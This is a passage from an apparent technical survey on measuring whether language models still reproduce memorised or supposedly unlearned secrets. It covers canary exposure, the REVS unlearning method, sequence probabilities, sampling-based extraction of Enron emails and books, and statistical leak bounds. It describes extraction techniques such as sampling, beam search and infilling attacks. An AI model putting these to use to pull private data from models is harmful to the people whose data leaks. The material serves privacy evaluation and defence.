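Choosing the most frequent tokens gave the worst results on both measures, probably because those tokens also occur in many other addresses, so suppressing them does more damage elsewhere. The rarest tokens did best, but they beat random ones by only 1.4 points in specificity, and the comparison doesn't include the spread between runs.

The efficacy figures are also hard to compare because Efficacy@100 covers the tokens that a method tried to suppress, which presumably differ from row to row. Rare tokens may fall out of the top 100 more easily than frequent ones. To find out which choice protects the addresses best, an evaluator would have to score all the tokens of each address in every row, or sample answers and count how many contain the address.

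### Exposure: ranking the whole sequence

Exposure makes it unnecessary to combine token ranks, because it ranks the whole sequence once. Carlini and colleagues designed it for canaries, which are made-up secrets that a tester adds to the training data to find out whether a model memorises them. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, such as all 10,000 four-digit codes, and computes the model's probability for each complete value. The true value's place in this list is its rank, and

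exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true value).

For a four-digit code, exposure is 13.29 if the true code ranks first, 9.97 if it ranks 10th, 6.64 if it ranks 100th and 0 if it ranks last. Each additional point halves the share of candidates that are at least as likely as the true value, so an exposure of 10 means the true value is in the top 1/1,024 of candidates.

A smaller example shows how the rank of a sequence can differ from the ranks of its tokens. Suppose a code has two digits, each from 0 to 3, so there are 16 candidates. For the first digit, the model gives 0 a probability of 0.4 and 1 a probability of 0.3. After 0, all four digits are about equally likely, so every code that starts with 0 has a probability of about 0.10. After 1, the model gives 3 a probability of 0.9, so the code 13 has a probability of 0.27. It ranks first among the 16 and has the highest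 possible exposure, 4. Greedy decoding never produces 13, because it picks 0 as the first digit.

Carlini and colleagues observed a real model in which the most likely number did not begin with the most likely digit. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, and that number ranked first among all one billion nine-digit candidates. It was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differs from it in one digit. But the digit most likely to follow "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed the inserted number.

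Exposure and Efficacy@100 give opposite results for the two models with the nine-digit number. There are a billion candidate numbers, so the maximum exposure is 29.9. If model A is nearly certain of the first six digits, only the 149 numbers with likelier endings rank above the true one, and exposure is 22.7. For model B, suppose that the ranking of tokens at each position does not depend on the earlier digits. Then every number made up of tokens from the top 41 at each position is at least as likely as the true one. There are 68,921 of these numbers, so exposure is at most 13.8.

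A secret that the model has never seen has a random place in the list, so its exposure is usually above zero. Half of such secrets have an exposure of at least 1, a quarter have at least 2 and about one in a thousand has at least 10. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) puts the average at about 1.44 and recommends using the median, which is 1, because a few extreme values can distort the average. If the secrets were random, this gives an unlearning test a reference point even without a retrained model. Over many secrets, one would expect a median close to 1 from a model that had never seen them. A median close to 0 would mean that the model ranks the true values near the bottom of the list, which is also a trace of the forget set.

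A secret can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in an answer. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by adding random phrases to its training data. Even a phrase added 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 and was still not a very likely output. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) rank codes against all 10,000 four-digit alternatives. They separately measure whether greedy decoding produces the code, because ranking first does not guarantee that it will.

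Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the exposure of one secret depends on which other secrets are in the training data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on canaries that appeared between two and 64 times each, and even those that appeared twice had exposure well above chance. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to chance. An exposure score from one set of test secrets may therefore not carry over to another set, or to real private data.

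The score also depends on the list of candidates. With 63 decoys, exposure cannot exceed 6, however well the model has memorised the secret. If the decoys are implausible, the secret ranks high even if the model has not memorised it. Numbers have an obvious set of alternatives, but there is no natural list of every email address a person might have had. Wu and colleagues therefore used exposure for phone numbers, mean reciprocal rank for names, and perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model) for full sentences.

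Scoring every candidate in a long list takes a lot of computation, so a tester can draw a random sample and count what fraction is at least as likely as the secret. This works poorly for the most exposed secrets, because even a large sample may contain no likelier candidate. Carlini and colleagues solve this by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled scores and extending it to the secret's score. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the true maximum, which they consider useful because it distinguishes a secret that narrowly ranks first from one that is far ahead.

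### How REVS demotes a token

In REVS, a neuron is one column of a weight matrix in the model's feed-forward layers. When the neuron is active, it adds that column to the hidden state. REVS multiplies the column by the model's final matrix to get a logit for each token, and the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest logits.

To suppress a token, REVS starts with the prompt that precedes the secret and finds the layers whose output ranks the token too high. In each of these layers, it selects the most active neurons for that prompt (1,000 in Llama-3-8B) and edits the ones that promote the token most strongly.

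REVS first sets the token's logit in the neuron to −10. The conversion back into weights is not exact, so the token may end up at a different rank than intended. REVS then checks the rank, multiplies the logit by 1.3 if the token is still too high or by 0.8 if it has dropped too far, and repeats this until the rank is close enough. For Llama-3-8B, the goal was a rank within 5,000 of 105,000, in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

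The method continues with the next neuron until the token ranks around 750th in the output of the whole layer, or until it has edited the maximum number of neurons, which was 45 per layer for email addresses and 130 for social security numbers. A rank of 750 is well past the cut-off of 100, but it applies to single layers and not to the model's final output.

DEPN, an earlier and blunter method from Wu and colleagues, sets the chosen neurons to zero. When Ashuach and colleagues tested zeroing on GPT-J-6B, they got an Efficacy@100 of 74 percent with five neurons, but the model could no longer reproduce any of the other addresses. With one neuron, specificity was 32 percent and efficacy only 7 percent. The row for REVS in that comparison seems to repeat scores from a different test, but in the paper's main results for the same model and type of data, REVS had an efficacy of 97 percent and a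 specificity of 69 percent.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

The main experiment used three kinds of secrets. Ashuach and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama-3-8B could reproduce exactly from the preceding text. They also had another language model write 200 sentences with gaps for personal details, filled in invented social security numbers, and trained Llama on the sentences until it had memorised the numbers.

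In each run, the forget set contained 50 email or web addresses, or half of the social security sentences. The remaining secrets formed the retain set, so specificity measures whether the model can still recite other secrets of the same kind. This is a demanding test of precision, although a real provider would be unlikely to want the model to retain those secrets.

The researchers compared REVS with six other methods, all of which targeted the same tokens. They used versions of RMU and NPO adapted to single tokens, with NPO-KL adding a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. FT-L is gradient ascent with a limit on how far any weight can move. MEMIT normally inserts facts into a model, and the researchers reversed its objective to lower the probability of the target tokens. Head-Projection trains the model to keep the target out of the 100 highest logits, and Max-Entropy trains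 it towards a flatter distribution. The researchers tuned every method on the email and social security data at cut-off 100, and reused the email settings for web addresses.

The table gives Efficacy@100 followed by specificity, both in percent and averaged over six random splits of the data. Before unlearning, efficacy is 0 and specificity is 100.

| Method | Social security numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses |
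|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 64 / 24 | 53 / 49 | 59 / 19 |
| MEMIT | 31 / 23 | 64 / 25 | 34 / 12 |
| Max-Entropy | 5 / 1 | 70 / 20 | 33 / 8 |
| Head-Projection | 3 / 4 | 64 / 20 | 26 / 7 |
| RMU | 13 / 39 | 15 / 33 | 12 / 42 |
| NPO-KL | 39 / 6 | 24 / 51 | 11 / 51 |
| REVS | 99 / 82 | 60 / 66 | 78 / 31 |

On social security numbers, REVS performs by far the best on both measures. These were the most artificial secrets, because the model had learned them in a short extra round of training. Each number appeared in five sentences, and the researchers used only one for unlearning. On the other four, the score was 90 percent, so a new context made some of the numbers easier to reach again. REVS also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 47.8 to 44.2 percent. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this happened because the unlearning targets were numbers.

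On email addresses, Max-Entropy, Head-Projection and MEMIT all have higher efficacy than REVS. But after unlearning with these methods, the model could reproduce only 20 to 25 percent of the other addresses, compared with 66 percent after REVS. Much of their apparent success may therefore come from general damage to the model's memory for addresses. A model that wrote random characters would have almost perfect efficacy. Specificity reveals this damage, but MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, does not. After unlearning email addresses with any of the methods, the model scored between 61.8 and 62.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as the original model.

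REVS itself has this problem on web addresses, where it destroyed more than two thirds of the secrets it was supposed to keep. NPO-KL preserved 51 percent of them but hardly suppressed the forget set. Ashuach and colleagues combine suppression and preservation in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. By that score, REVS ranks first on all three kinds of secrets, with 44 on web addresses and 62 on email addresses.

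REVS has a smaller lead on GPT-J-6B. For email addresses, its combined score was 80.7, compared with 78.8 for Head-Projection, which preserved more of the other addresses. For social security numbers, MEMIT almost matched REVS in efficacy and had a higher specificity (84 percent compared with 70), but its suppression generalized less well to new sentences.

An average Efficacy@100 does not show how many secrets top-k sampling can still produce. REVS's score of 60 percent on email addresses could mean that 30 of the 50 addresses have a token outside the top 100 and the other 20 are as exposed as before. It could also mean that the hardest token of every address ranks 60th, in which case top-k sampling with k = 100 could produce all 50. Reporting the share of secrets with a full score alongside the average would distinguish these cases.

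## The probability of a whole sequence and the number of tries

Token ranks can show that top-k sampling will never produce a sequence, but how often a reachable sequence appears depends on its probability. The sequence probability is the chance that one sampled answer is exactly the target. For a prompt x and a target of L tokens, y_1 to y_L, it is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the correct tokens before it:

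p_z = q(y_1 | x) × q(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × q(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_(L−1)).

Here q is the distribution the system samples from, after temperature scaling and any top-k or top-p cut. If the settings discard even one target token, the product is zero. The maximum rule detects this case for top-k sampling.

In the "13 years" example, the invented token probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 multiply to give a sequence probability of 0.045, so about one answer in 22 would begin with the secret. If the target has to be the complete answer, the product also includes the probability of the special token that ends the text.

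### Computing it without sampling

An evaluator could estimate p_z by sampling many answers and counting the exact matches, but a sequence with a probability of one in a million would take millions of samples. Teacher forcing gives the exact value in one pass. The model can only produce the target by generating each of its prefixes in turn, so only the next-token distributions after those prefixes matter. The evaluator applies the decoding settings to the logits at each position, looks up the true token's probability, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities, because multiplying many small probabilities can give a number too small for a computer to store.

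Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked this shortcut on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training data (*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, 2024). They drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the target texts appeared about as often as the calculation predicted. The saved logits can also be reused with other decoding settings, or with a different split between prompt and target, without running the model again.

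### How many tries it takes

The usual test for memorised text is discoverable extraction. A tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the suffix exactly. Hayes and colleagues sample n continuations instead of using the single greedy one. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability of producing the exact suffix at least once in n independent tries is at least p.

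The number of tries follows from the sequence probability. One try misses the target with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − p_z)^n. The condition is therefore

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or (1 − p_z)^n ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − p_z) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

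| Sequence probability | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.162 | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When the probability p_z of sampling the sequence in one try is small, it takes about 2.3/p_z tries to have a 90 percent chance of sampling it at least once. This formula assumes that every try starts from the same prompt. It does not apply when a user asks for another answer in the same conversation, because the prompt then includes the earlier answers.

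Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no standard values for n and p. They argue that a provider might accept a high risk for a stock phrase but not for a phone number, and that a limit on queries can keep n below what an attacker would need. Such a limit has to apply to all users combined, since a thousand users with one try each are together as likely to extract the text as one user with a thousand tries.

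### One second-ranked token

The 0.162 in the table comes from a passage in the training data of Pythia 12B. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens and examined the next 50. The correct token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions, so greedy decoding copied the passage up to that point. At the 37th position, the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text.

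All 13 remaining tokens ranked first as long as the text before them was correct. A sampler that drew the second-ranked token was therefore very likely to complete the passage. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1 produced the full 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2 percent. Generating the passage once takes about six tries on average, and at least a 90 percent chance of generating it requires 14.

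The one token that greedy decoding gets wrong can be the key fact. Another example text was about a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Summer Olympics. The greedy continuation gave the year as 1984, both in the article and in the list of categories at the end. The exact text had a probability of 9 percent. A greedy test would have missed it, but 25 samples would have about a 90 percent chance of including it at least once.

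### What greedy decoding missed in the Enron emails

The main experiment used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron in the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia. No one had tried to make these models unlearn anything, so the results concern ordinary memorisation. The prefix and suffix again had 50 tokens each, and the sampler used k = 40 and a temperature of 1.

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extractable with unlimited tries |
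|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Top-k sampling limits the rates in the right-hand column. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes contain at least one token outside the 40 most likely, so this setting can never produce them. With unlimited tries, sampling from the whole vocabulary would raise the rate to 100 percent. The 9.04 percent is therefore a limit for one decoding setting, and some of the emails it includes would take an enormous number of tries to produce. With plain sampling at temperature 1, about 250 suffixes were almost certain to appear within 100 tries. This gives a more practical rate of 2.5 percent, which is still nearly twice the greedy rate.

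Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If every token in a 50-token suffix is the model's most likely choice, with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding prints the suffix every time. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, so a sampler produces it about once in 194 tries. For Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues found that the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 tries. When they required near certainty (p = 0.999), it took more than 169 tries.

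The paper on *PrivacyGuard*, Meta's privacy-testing toolkit (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar experiment on Pythia 12B with its own selection of 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding reproduced 4.5 percent of the suffixes. With top-k sampling, 6.8 percent had a sequence probability above 0.01, but only 1.4 percent had one above 0.5. So whether the greedy rate is too high or too low depends on how many answers a user draws. Hayes and colleagues found a greedy rate of 3.07 percent for the same model, but Melis and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to how a tester filters and prepares the emails, so small differences between studies may mean little.

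The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection. But for the same p, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of tries. This could happen if Pythia 1B had more suffixes in which every token ranks first, while GPT-Neo had more in which one or two tokens rank a close second. The choice of measure could likewise change which unlearning method looks more effective.

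### Books and realistic budgets

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 200 books and 14 open models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of its second half given its first. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.001, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

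Averages poorly predicted how much of any one book a model had memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the collection that contains the 200 books. The next table shows how much of two of these books lay in passages above a given probability.

| Book (Llama 3.1 70B) | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
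| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. An unlearning test that averages over a large forget set could likewise miss a few works that the model still reproduces.

The result also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A sequence that has a low probability after a short prompt may therefore have a high one after a longer quotation from the same work.

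The formula for n also does not cover every way of generating text. The same researchers used beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel and keeps the best, to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Beam search involves no chance, so one run was enough. However, it requires control over decoding, which people have with a downloaded model but usually not with a chatbot.

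A model can memorise a passage that is practically impossible to sample. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that a sequence with a probability of 10^−21 needs about 3 × 10^21 tries to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They found that 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B assigned a higher probability than it assigned to any passage in a comparable book it had never seen. But only 12.3 percent of the book lay in passages with at least a 95 percent chance of appearing within 100,000 tries.

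One proposal is to count text as extractably memorised only if it passes both tests. For unlearning, this means a fall in probability from 10^−10 to 10^−16 is a real change in the model but makes no difference to what users see. A fall from 0.1 to 0.001 is much smaller as a ratio, but it raises the number of tries needed for a 90 percent chance of producing the text at least once from 22 to 2,302.

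### Copies that are almost exact

A sequence probability covers one exact string of tokens, so it is a lower bound on the chance that an answer reveals the content. It leaves out answers that contain only part of the target or that split the same words into different tokens. An evaluator must add up the probabilities of all possible tokenisations of the text to get the probability of the text itself.

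Paraphrases are a bigger problem for long answers. Raising TOFU's length-adjusted probability score to the power of the number of tokens in the answer gives the sequence probability. For a 30-token answer, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a sequence probability of about 4 percent, and a score of 0.33 to about 4 in 10^15. At a score of 0.33, no one would see that exact answer in practice, but the model might still give the author's birthplace or genre in nearly every answer.

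Hayes and colleagues also define a relaxed version, (ε, n, p)-discoverable extraction, which accepts any suffix within a distance ε of the target. The distance might be the number of tokens that differ, or the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The formula for n stays the same, but p_z becomes the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable suffixes.

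This sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a 50-token suffix, there are about 1.6 million ways to change one token and about 1.25 trillion ways to change two, and each variant would need its own teacher-forced score. The alternative, sampling answers and counting those that are close enough, also takes a lot of computation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a reliable figure for a total probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Only about 100 of those samples would be close enough to count.

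Their lower-compute method uses a modified beam search. At each position, it extends the 20 most likely partial continuations with each of their 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most likely results. After the last position, it has up to 800 complete continuations with exact probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the target. The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

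The search works well for memorised text because a likely sequence can depart from the top-ranked token at only a few positions. Each departure at least halves the sequence's probability, so a 50-token sequence with a probability of at least 0.001 can have no more than nine. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact continuation had a probability of 14 percent under Llama 1 13B, and all the continuations that the search found within five token edits had a combined probability of 72 percent.

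In a larger comparison, the researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The sampling row shows the number of sequences with a probability of at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact copy | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

In this experiment, allowing small edits found slightly more memorised text than replacing greedy decoding with sampling did. Making both changes found about four times as much as the usual greedy test.

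Under top-k sampling, Llama 2 70B gave 1,289 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* an exact probability of zero, yet near copies of each had a combined probability of at least 0.001. Many of the differences were trivial. In one case, the only edit was an extra space after a dash, and near copies had a combined probability of 78 percent. An unlearning method that suppresses single tokens could therefore push one token of a passage out of the top 40 and reduce the exact sequence probability to zero, while users would still get the passage with different punctuation.

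### Models that do not write from left to right

The one-pass calculation relies on a fixed order of tokens, which diffusion language models don't have. They start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, often several at a time and in varying positions. They can generate the same answer in many orders with different probabilities, so one pass isn't enough to calculate the answer's probability.

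*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the probability over many random patterns of blanks. On 200 examples, averages over 1,024 patterns agreed well with the share of exact copies in 100,000 generated texts.

They also prove that, for a fixed order, splitting generation into finer steps cannot make an exact copy less likely, as long as additional correct context never makes the correct tokens less likely. When a model fills in several blanks at once, it chooses each token without using the others as context. In the "13 years" example, it would have to choose "3" and "years" without the first token, "1", even though having that token makes the rest of the secret easy to predict.

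To compare the two kinds of model, Luo and colleagues trained them on Enron emails and gave them 3,000 prompts that led up to an email address and 3,000 that led up to a phone number. The table shows how many items had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 tries.

| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model, 1.1B | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion model, 1.1B, all blanks at once | 0 | 0 |
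| Diffusion model, 1.1B, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion), all blanks at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion), one token per step | 179 | 23 |

Diffusion models can use the text after a secret as well as the text before it, but the test that made them seem much safer at equal size gave them only the text before. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) considers an attacker who has a copy of the training text with the personal details blacked out. Having the model fill in the missing details recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of them as prompting with the preceding text alone, and closed much of the gap with a left-to-right model of similar size. A prefix-only test therefore overestimates the number of tries needed to extract a secret from a diffusion model whenever the surrounding text is public.

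### Applying the measure after unlearning

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) uses sequence probabilities to define successful unlearning of songs and books. Passages from the target works that were extractable before unlearning should no longer be extractable, while extractable passages from all other works should remain extractable. The model should still be able to answer questions about the target works, because the aim is only to stop it from copying them.

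A yes-or-no threshold can make unlearning look more effective than it is. With a threshold of 0.001, a passage whose probability falls from 0.0011 to 0.0009 counts as a success, although the number of tries needed for a 90 percent chance of sampling it at least once rises only from about 2,100 to about 2,600. Reporting the number of tries before and after unlearning would show how small the change is.

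Limits on the probabilities of single tokens can also limit the probability of a whole answer. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove such a bound for their method, MASC, which tries to keep each forgotten token below a set probability. If 21 tokens of a 40-token answer each have a probability of at most 0.70, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.70^21, or about one in 1,800, however likely the other 19 tokens are. An attacker would need at least 4,100 tries for a 90 percent chance of an exact copy. This example matches MASC's loosest condition for stopping training on TOFU, which allows up to 47.5 percent of tokens to exceed the limit. But that percentage is an average over several examples, so a single answer may have fewer suppressed tokens and a much weaker guarantee.

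Even a strong guarantee of this kind covers only the exact wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright under EU law, tested models that had unlearned a set of stories with NPO. Exact matches fell to zero and word overlap to a level typical of heavy paraphrase, but the generated stories still resembled the originals in their expression. The study suggests that NPO may have changed how the models told the stories without making them unlearn the stories.

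## Measuring leakage from many sampled answers

A sequence probability covers one wording of the forgotten content, or at best that wording and its close copies, so it misses paraphrases. Nobody can list every sentence that reveals an author's birthplace and add up their probabilities. An evaluator can instead sample many answers from the model and check each one for the fact.

The check requires a core metric, a rule that compares one sampled answer with the true answer and returns a leakage score between 0 and 1. Some core metrics count shared words, while others use a second model to judge whether the answer reveals the fact. The choice of metric can change the result considerably.

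Sampling also makes the test less dependent on particular sentences. TOFU's forget quality score compares the likelihoods a model assigns to paraphrased answers. *Reference Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, by Cho, Hwang and colleagues, reports that this score is highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers. When answers are sampled, the model produces the wording, although the core metric still needs a true answer for comparison.

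The test runs quickly on small models. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions from a one-billion-parameter model. Generating the 80,000 answers took about ten minutes, and scoring them took another half hour.

### Average, upper bound and worst of k

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 answers to one question and 10 of them leak the fact. There are three common ways to summarise this result.

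The average score of 0.01 estimates how often a single answer leaks. The true rate may be higher, but its upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, is about 1.7 percent. The third summary, the worst of k, describes a user who draws k answers and needs only one to leak. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 answers leaks.

All three use the same scores, but they can give very different impressions of a model. For example, a model that leaks in one percent of its answers will probably leak at least once in a hundred tries, but the first description sounds much safer.

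### Bounding the leak rate

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed evaluating unlearning with statistical bounds. Their binary bound applies when each answer either leaks or does not. If S of n sampled answers leak, the bound is

M_bin = the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S.

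Here α is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, so α = 0.05 gives 95 percent confidence. This is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, the leak rate at which a sample would have S or fewer leaks with probability α. Any higher rate would make so few leaks less likely.

If no answer leaks, the formula becomes simple. At a leak rate of p, the probability of n leak-free answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives

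M_bin = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 1,024 leak-free answers and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.29 percent. At that leak rate, 1,000 further answers would include at least one leak with a probability of about 95 percent, because the bound is the rate at which 1,024 answers would all be leak-free only 5 percent of the time. A clean sample therefore gives little assurance that someone who draws as many answers as the evaluator did won't see a leak.

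The next table shows how the guarantee improves with larger samples. The last column assumes the true leak rate equals the bound.

| Leak-free answers in the test | Upper bound on the leak rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a leak in 1,000 further tries |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To lower the chance in the last column to 5 percent, an evaluator would need about 58,000 leak-free answers to the same question. The true leak rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but an evaluator can't tell that from the sample.

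Testing many questions weakens the guarantee further. If an evaluator computes a 95 percent bound for each of 400 questions, up to 20 of the bounds could be too low on average. A simple correction is to divide α by the number of questions, which gives 95 percent confidence that all 400 bounds are correct. With 1,024 leak-free answers per question, this raises each bound from 0.29 to 0.87 percent.

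### What the bound found in the Harry Potter model

Scholten and colleagues applied the binary bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the material. With sampled answers, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

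The study's default was 1,024 answers per question and 99 percent confidence. With those settings, the upper bound exceeds 10 percent only if about 80 or more of the answers contain the keyword, so the high bounds here are not just an effect of small sample size. For more than a third of the questions, at least about one answer in 13 included the right word. Some of these answers could be guesses or contain the keyword for other reasons, and there is no retrained model to compare with.

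The guarantee covers only the tested decoding settings and, like a token's rank, only the tested prompt. Scholten and colleagues name the fixed prompts as a limitation. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) address this in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning* by querying the model with several inputs of similar meaning and sampling repeatedly from each.

Sampling is now one of several standard ways to test whether unlearned content can be recovered. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for multi-step reasoning questions, uses Scholten and colleagues' sampling test alongside two other recovery methods. One repeats key words from the prompt, and the other stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which can undo small changes made during unlearning.

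### Scores between 0 and 1

Many core metrics return partial scores, such as the share of a true answer's words that appear in the sampled one. For these, Scholten and colleagues offer a general bound on the probability that the next answer scores above a threshold x:

M_gen(x) = share of sampled answers scoring above x + √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

The added margin depends only on the sample size and the confidence level, and is 0.038 for 1,024 answers at 95 percent confidence. Even if no sampled answer scores above x, the general bound is therefore 3.8 percent, about 13 times the binary bound for the same sample. Lowering the general bound to the binary bound of 0.29 percent would take about 175,000 answers.

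The general bound is looser because it holds for every threshold at once, so an evaluator can choose the threshold x after seeing the scores. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the evaluator can instead count every answer scoring above it as a leak and use the binary bound. When leaks are rare, this gives a much stronger guarantee from the same samples.

The same paper also derives upper bounds on the average score and on its standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. For everyday use during development, it combines the two sample values, without a guarantee, in the expectation-deviation score:

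ED score = average + 2 × standard deviation.

A more cautious evaluator could choose a factor larger than 2. The next table gives the results for Phi-1.5 on TOFU with a 10 percent forget set. The core metric was word overlap, and the sampler used a top-p of 0.9. The last row is Scholten and colleagues' own method, which adds a loss that makes answers to forget-set questions less varied.

| Method | Greedy score | Average of samples | Standard deviation | ED score |
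|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| GradDiff | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| NPO with entropy loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The ED scores match the formula to within rounding. For the first four methods they are clearly higher than the greedy scores, but only because of the standard deviation, since no method has a higher average under sampling than under greedy decoding. The sampled answers vary, so some must overlap with the true answers more than the average does, but the table does not show how many contain the forgotten fact.

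A standard deviation is also a poor detector of rare leaks. Suppose one model leaks a secret completely in one answer out of 1,000 and otherwise scores 0. Its average is 0.001, its standard deviation is about 0.03, and its ED score is about 0.06. Suppose another model never reveals the secret, but half of its answers share enough ordinary words with the true answer to score 0.3 and the other half score 0.1. Its ED score is 0.4, so it looks far worse than the first model, although only the first one leaks. The ED score also isn't a probability, because a model that leaks completely in half of its answers and otherwise scores 0 has an ED score of 1.5.

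### leak@k: the most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the worst case directly. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)].

S_1 to S_k are the core metric's scores for k independent answers to the same question. The sampling budget, k, is the number of answers a user draws. If the core metric gives only 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. For a single question with leak rate p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that applies to exact copies.

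The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and record the highest score. This is correct on average, but it depends heavily on luck. The better method is to draw a larger number of answers, n, and average the highest score over every possible group of k among them. There is no need to go through the groups one by one. If s_1 ≤ s_2 ≤ … ≤ s_n are the scores in ascending order, with s_0 = 0, the estimate is

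sum over j from 1 to n of (s_j − s_(j−1)) × (1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction C(j−1, k) / C(n, k) is the share of groups that contain only answers ranked below the j-th, so the term in brackets is the share of groups whose highest score is at least s_j.

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. Of the six pairs, one has a maximum of 0, two have a maximum of 0.5, and the three that include the last answer have a maximum of 1. The average is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 2/3. In the formula, only the third and fourth scores contribute, with 0.5 × 5/6 and 0.5 × 3/6, which also add up to 2/3. Drawing just one pair would have given 0, 0.5 or 1.

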